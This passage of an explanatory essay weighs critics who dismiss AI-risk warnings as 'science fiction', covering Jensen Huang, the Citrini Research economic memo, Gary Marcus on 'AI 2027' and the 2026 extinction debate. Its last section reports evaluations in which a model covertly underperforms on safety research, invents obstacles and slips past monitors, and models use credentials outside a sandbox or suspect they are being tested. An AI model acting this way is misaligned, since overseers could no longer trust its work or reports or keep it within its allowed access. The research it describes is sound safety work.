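No company has yet built the machines described in the gravest warnings about AI, so critics can more easily call those warnings science fiction, and the charge is harder to answer. Diplomats in Geneva, by contrast, could look at a drone and argue about whether it fitted a definition. Critics have also used the label for warnings with very little in common, from the end of humanity to a fall in house prices.

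### Jensen Huang's two objections

Huang used the label in January and July 2026, objecting to different things each time. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* quotes him telling the podcast No Priors in January that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative." He said he appreciated that many people had grown up enjoying science fiction, "but it's not helpful."

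Huang's reasons in January were mostly about the effects of the warnings and the motives behind them, but a warning can be unhelpful and still be true. He argued that pessimism discourages investment in making AI safe, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams "doomsday" AI narratives* (Çelebi, 2026). He also thought no company should ask a government for more regulation, and he called the intentions of those who do "clearly deeply conflicted", in a passage Slashdot quotes from Business Insider. But TechSpot reports that he admitted it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

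By July he was dismissing one side entirely. He told Axios it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He thought scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict the technology because of things that hadn't happened.

Huang denied two very different claims about probability. An AI could take half the jobs in America by doing exactly what employers paid for, but to end humanity it would have to escape its makers' control or work for somebody who wanted a catastrophe. Evidence against one claim might not count against the other, and Huang offered little evidence against either. The fact that neither has happened yet is a weak reason to dismiss them, because both warnings are about machines more capable than today's.

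Huang's point about fear is better, because slow adoption does harm. If AI would help doctors find tumours, patients will die because hospitals were frightened away from it. Anyone deciding on a precaution should weigh those deaths, but they don't make the danger any less likely. Huang also told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations that would favour them. That is an objection to their motives, and it applies equally to Huang, whose company sells more chips when more people use AI.

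### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, five months before Huang's interview, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a warning written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". In the memo, AI works very well and never disobeys people, but its success has just pushed American unemployment to 10.2 per cent and has left the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak.

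The trouble starts with software. By 2026, AI tools are so good at programming that a company can credibly threaten to write its own software instead of renting it, and one purchasing manager uses that threat to get a 30 per cent discount. ServiceNow, which charges its clients for each employee who uses its products, loses 15 per cent of its licences when those clients cut 15 per cent of their staff. It then lays off staff of its own and spends the savings on AI. Other companies do the same, and each round of spending on AI makes more layoffs possible.

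In 2027, people let AI agents do their shopping. An agent has no favourite app, so it compares DoorDash, the food delivery company, with twenty rivals every time, and it looks for ways to avoid the 2 to 3 per cent fee on card payments. A product manager who used to earn $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and thousands of people like her are pushing down other drivers' pay. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so shops and restaurants suffer too. Software companies default on their loans, many of which turn out to belong to life insurers. By June 2028, borrowers with excellent credit are starting to miss mortgage payments.

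Citrini Research argues that a slump wouldn't stop companies from buying AI. In its example, a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI later spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI spending quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. Such a company has more reason to buy AI when sales fall, so Citrini Research calls the process a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

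This is a mechanism claim, and the memo states its steps more clearly than most fiction does. But the memo mixes real facts with invented ones in a way that makes them hard to tell apart. Zendesk, a customer service software company, did borrow about $5 billion when investors bought it in 2022. Its default in September 2027 and the Financial Times headline announcing it are invented.

### Did a story move the stock market?

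The memo appeared on a Sunday. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or 1.7 per cent. Literary Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* concedes that the memo was probably not solely responsible and that most of the shares soon seemed to recover. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says this may have been the first such fall "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

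The fall in stocks had other possible causes. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (PBS News, 2026) mentions President Trump's new tariffs first and worries about AI second. TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* attributes a large part of the fall to Anthropic, whose products investors saw as a threat to other companies.

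The best evidence that the memo mattered comes from the companies it named. In a forum discussion also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, someone noted that DoorDash was down 6.6 per cent that day, Mastercard 5.8 per cent and American Express 7.2 per cent. Tariffs don't obviously explain why those three fell so much further than the index. But Citrini Research had picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and investors were already selling shares in such companies. Isolating the memo's effect would require comparing the companies it named with equally vulnerable ones it left out.

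Even if the memo caused the whole fall, the fall would be evidence about investors in February 2026 and hardly any about the economy in 2028. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of "The War of the Worlds", which presented a Martian invasion as news. Krugman says thousands of Americans panicked, though the scale of the panic is disputed. He thinks both audiences were already anxious, in 1938 because of the Depression and the approach of war, and in 2026 because of the tariffs and the possibility that Trump would attack Iran.

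The comparison may explain the reaction, but it can't show that the memo was wrong. A listener in 1938 could check whether Martians had landed by telephoning a friend in New Jersey, but nobody in 2026 could check what would happen in 2028. Krugman relied on separate economic reasons for thinking that Citrini Research was wrong.

### The accounting objection

Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "science fiction" (Deep News, *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*). Unlike many people who use the label, he gave a reason, saying that the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics" (PYMNTS, *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*). In his view, AI will either increase production, income and spending, or fail to deliver on its promise.

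*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a rebuttal published by the trading firm Citadel Securities two days after the memo, explains the accounting. Whatever an economy produces and sells is income for somebody. If measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Output therefore can't keep rising while total demand collapses.

That is a good objection to what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't refute the recession the memo describes, because Citrini Research has total output falling by the second quarter of 2027. Productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise while total output falls. If people produce 5 per cent more per hour but work 10 per cent fewer hours, total output falls by 5.5 per cent.

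The more important disagreement is about what happens to the money that workers lose. In the memo's example, employees lose $30 million. AI suppliers get half of it, and the rest goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Suppose the employees would have spent 90 per cent of the money and the recipients spend only 60 per cent (both figures are invented). Spending then falls from $27 million to $18 million. But if the recipients invest the remaining 40 per cent in new data centres, total demand doesn't fall. Citadel Securities expects owners to spend or invest much of their profits, and expects democratic governments to help people who lose their jobs. Even in the memo, technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, which would reduce the slump.

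Krugman makes a similar argument about prices. If AI makes some things cheaper, people who still have their jobs can buy more of everything else. He sees only one way AI could cause a recession, which is if the losers are so deeply in debt that they cut their spending by much more than the winners increase theirs. He says there is no evidence for that. But roughly the second half of the memo is about debt, including $2.5 trillion of private lending and $13 trillion of mortgages, and Krugman doesn't address it. Lenders' records could show how many borrowers in jobs exposed to AI could still make their payments if their income halved.

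Citadel Securities also challenges the claim that the loop has no brake. If companies everywhere replaced their staff at once, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise. People would then be cheaper than machines for some tasks, and companies would keep them. The memo doesn't take this limit into account, though how soon it takes effect depends on how fast suppliers can build data centres and how much more efficient AI becomes.

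The rebuttal's statistics are weak evidence against Citrini Research's memo, which didn't claim that the crisis had already started. In February 2026, unemployment was 4.28 per cent, advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before, and the share of people using AI daily at work was fairly stable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, treats the rise in advertisements as contradicting a claim by Citrini Research that software jobs were already collapsing. But the memo puts the sharp fall in advertisements at the end of 2026, and its closing passage says that in February the feedback loops "have not begun".

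Later unemployment figures also do little to show whether Citrini Research or its critics were right, because both expected unemployment to be fairly low in mid-2026. KPMG's *June 2026 jobs report* (2026) puts it at 4.2 per cent, with the fall mainly due to people leaving the labour market. The memo's predictions for October 2026 are better tests. They include fewer than 5.5 million job openings and a slowdown in ServiceNow's growth in new contracts from 23 to 14 per cent. Even then, a scorer would have to judge whether AI was the reason.

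Lichtenberg also reports a partial defence of the memo. During the Industrial Revolution, British output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". AI could have a similar effect, raising production and income while most workers get little of the gain. Yared's choice between general prosperity and a technology that disappoints leaves out this possibility. It wouldn't cause the crash the memo describes, since the British economy kept growing during the pause.

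Unlike the label "science fiction," the accounting argument shows which part of the memo is wrong and which questions about debt, investment and computing power remain open.

### Gary Marcus on "AI 2027"

A few weeks after "AI 2027" came out, Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science." He argues for this label at length in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, although he wants stricter laws on AI and mostly approves of the scenario's aim of getting people to act.

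Marcus's most important objection is that the scenario lacks a mechanism. Its fictional company builds a series of systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far more capable than the last, and he finds no adequate explanation of how. Agent-2, for instance, improves by training on data that other copies of it have produced. Marcus accepts that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to check made-up data about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. He also notices that when the technical account lacks detail, the story moves to a White House briefing where the president learns that the next system exists. This scene change, which would be good pacing in a thriller, leaves the argument without a premise it needs.

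Marcus also objects that the scenario depends on a series of unlikely events. If it requires eight independent events, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of all eight happening is about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid than to see the scenario happen.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent chance he gives each of the eight steps, which he calls generous without giving any evidence. At 50 per cent each, the chance of all eight would be 0.4 per cent, and at 80 per cent it would be 17 per cent. The steps also aren't independent, and the result applies only to this story. AI could cause a catastrophe without breeding the docile, human-like creatures that appear at the end of the story.

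Marcus conflates a late step with one that never happens. He says that a late breakthrough moves the whole timeline back, and that if a step never happens, the scenario fails. A delay refutes only the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, accept that delays are likely. In their reply to other critics, they imagine a 30 per cent chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Each is unlikely enough to leave out of the story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 66 per cent. They also bet a sceptic $100 that AI would reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Bets are a good way to settle disagreements about dates and abilities, but they don't work for human extinction because no winner could collect.

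Marcus thought there was only a small chance that reliable AI agents would be truly advancing AI research by the end of 2025. He pointed to a long history of missed deadlines, including predictions from 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That estimate doesn't show that agents met the 2025 deadline, but it suggests that within a year of it, AI was making a large difference to AI research at one company.

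In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took it as vindication and wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, probably wouldn't arrive this decade. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier.

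Marcus thinks stories like "AI 2027" speed up the race they are meant to slow. In his view, they help AI companies raise money by making the companies look powerful, and they encourage American and Chinese hawks to spend more. Huang fears that frightening stories slow AI down. Both could be right if customers hold back while investors and governments spend more, but neither offers measurements of these effects.

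### Machines that don't hate anyone

Many people who give these warnings dislike the films as much as Huang does. Russell made his own film partly to get rid of the Terminator image, and Eden found that most of the writers he studied dismissed the idea of a robot uprising. Yudkowsky described the alternative in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), writing that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it may have another use for the atoms you are made of.

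The darker ending of "AI 2027", which Marcus quotes, fits this description. By 2035, the AI has covered the Earth with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. It stores the genome of every species, including ours, in a memory bank. It has no further need for people, though it isn't angry with them.

An AI could also cause great harm by mistake. Sheckley's watchbirds attack a surgeon while trying to save lives, because their definition of murder is too broad. The objection that a machine has no reason to hate us therefore applies only to stories about hostile machines, such as *The Terminator*.

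But a warning can differ from the films and still be false. An indifferent machine is dangerous only if it pursues a goal that conflicts with ours and is capable enough that we can't stop it. Marcus disputed the first condition in 2025, when he wrote that no existing language model had a personality or drives in any deep sense. He also mentioned the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that machines are very unlikely ever to choose to enslave us. That argument is a better reply to the films than to Yudkowsky, whose warning is not about enslavement.

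### The extinction debate of September 2026

In September 2026 these arguments reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger publicly supported him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

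Many people took this for a blunder or for marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The marketing theory is an argument from interest, and an odd one, because admitting that you have no plan for controlling your product is not an obvious way to attract investors. Others had been giving similar numbers for years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people would survive. These figures don't all measure the same thing, so averaging them would be a mistake.

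The numbers also sound more precise than they are. Axios explains that people inside an AI company may use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if an aircraft maker had announced a one in ten chance of catastrophe. An aircraft maker can base its estimate on millions of flights. Readers can take Hubinger's figure seriously as an expert's judgement, but it is not a measurement, because it concerns something that has never happened.

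Waiting won't do much to test it either. Suppose you think it equally likely that the true chance of extinction within ten years is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving the decade is 90 per cent on the first estimate and 99.9 per cent on the second, so its survival should lower your confidence in the first only from 50 per cent to about 47. Huang remarks that the disaster hasn't happened, but after only a few years that is even weaker evidence.

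Present-day models can't settle the question either. According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, Hubinger considered them low-risk. His warning is about their successors. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if companies build a superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." A sceptic can accept this conditional claim and still doubt that anyone will build one soon, or expect alignment to improve first.

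Some of the best sceptical arguments concern speed. "AI 2027" predicted that AI research would become about 250 times faster once AI was doing it. Steve Newman, a critic of the paper, cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up part of a job can speed up the whole. If machines did 99 per cent of the work instantly and the other 1 per cent took as long as before, the job would be only 100 times faster. To make it 250 times faster, at most 0.4 per cent of the work could stay at the old speed. Newman expected at least one bottleneck to be bigger than that.

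Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once an AI is better than the best researchers at every part of their job, no human tasks remain to slow research down. He agreed that limited computing power might still slow it, because researchers need computers to run experiments, but thought that a clever enough AI could get over a hundred times more out of the same computers. That figure is a guess, since nobody has built such an AI. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic shows that AI can speed up research, but it is far smaller than a 250-fold increase.

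If Newman is right, people will probably have more time to notice and fix problems. His argument doesn't show that they will succeed, or that a slower AI would be safe.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, had given other reasons for optimism a year earlier (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote. He argued that several companies' models were about equally good, so none was racing ahead of the rest. He added that cheap models anyone could download were spreading the technology, and that models still needed people to give them context, check their output and set their goals.

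Competition is a fair reason to doubt that a single company's AI will take over. It is less reassuring if all the companies train their models in similar ways, because the models may share the same faults, as Sheckley's watchbirds did even though seven manufacturers built them. Models that anyone can download are also available to people who want to make a biological weapon, another danger in the September debate. Sacks's point about human supervision has weakened since August 2025 because AI agents have become much better at working on their own.

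### What companies can now test

Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can now test some of the behaviour that would lead up to a loss of control. One example is an AI secretly doing poor work on a task it objects to, an idea that could still have seemed like fiction in 2025.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model holds back on safety research. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. It didn't disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's automated monitors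 for bad behaviour mostly missed it.

Since the tasks were matched, their difficulty can't easily explain the gap. The possibility claim, that a model can do worse work on purpose without disclosing it, is therefore true. The finding also supports part of a mechanism claim. If companies rely on AI to do their safety research and it does over a third less than it could, they may overestimate how safe their next model is.

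However, the finding is weak evidence that an AI will try to take control of anything. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A model can quietly avoid work it disapproves of without any larger plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. The gap grew during part of Astra's training, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The behaviour could come from something like a principle, an imitation of characters in the training text, or an accident of how OpenAI rewarded the model.

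Other results look more encouraging. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and counted how often they used files or passwords from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. A sceptic can reasonably cite this as evidence that companies can correct dangerous behaviour once they have found it.

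Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. When the British government's AI Security Institute separately tested an early version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that would never misuse a password should get a low score in the sandbox, but so should one that misuses passwords only when it thinks nobody is checking. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or records of what it does in actual use.
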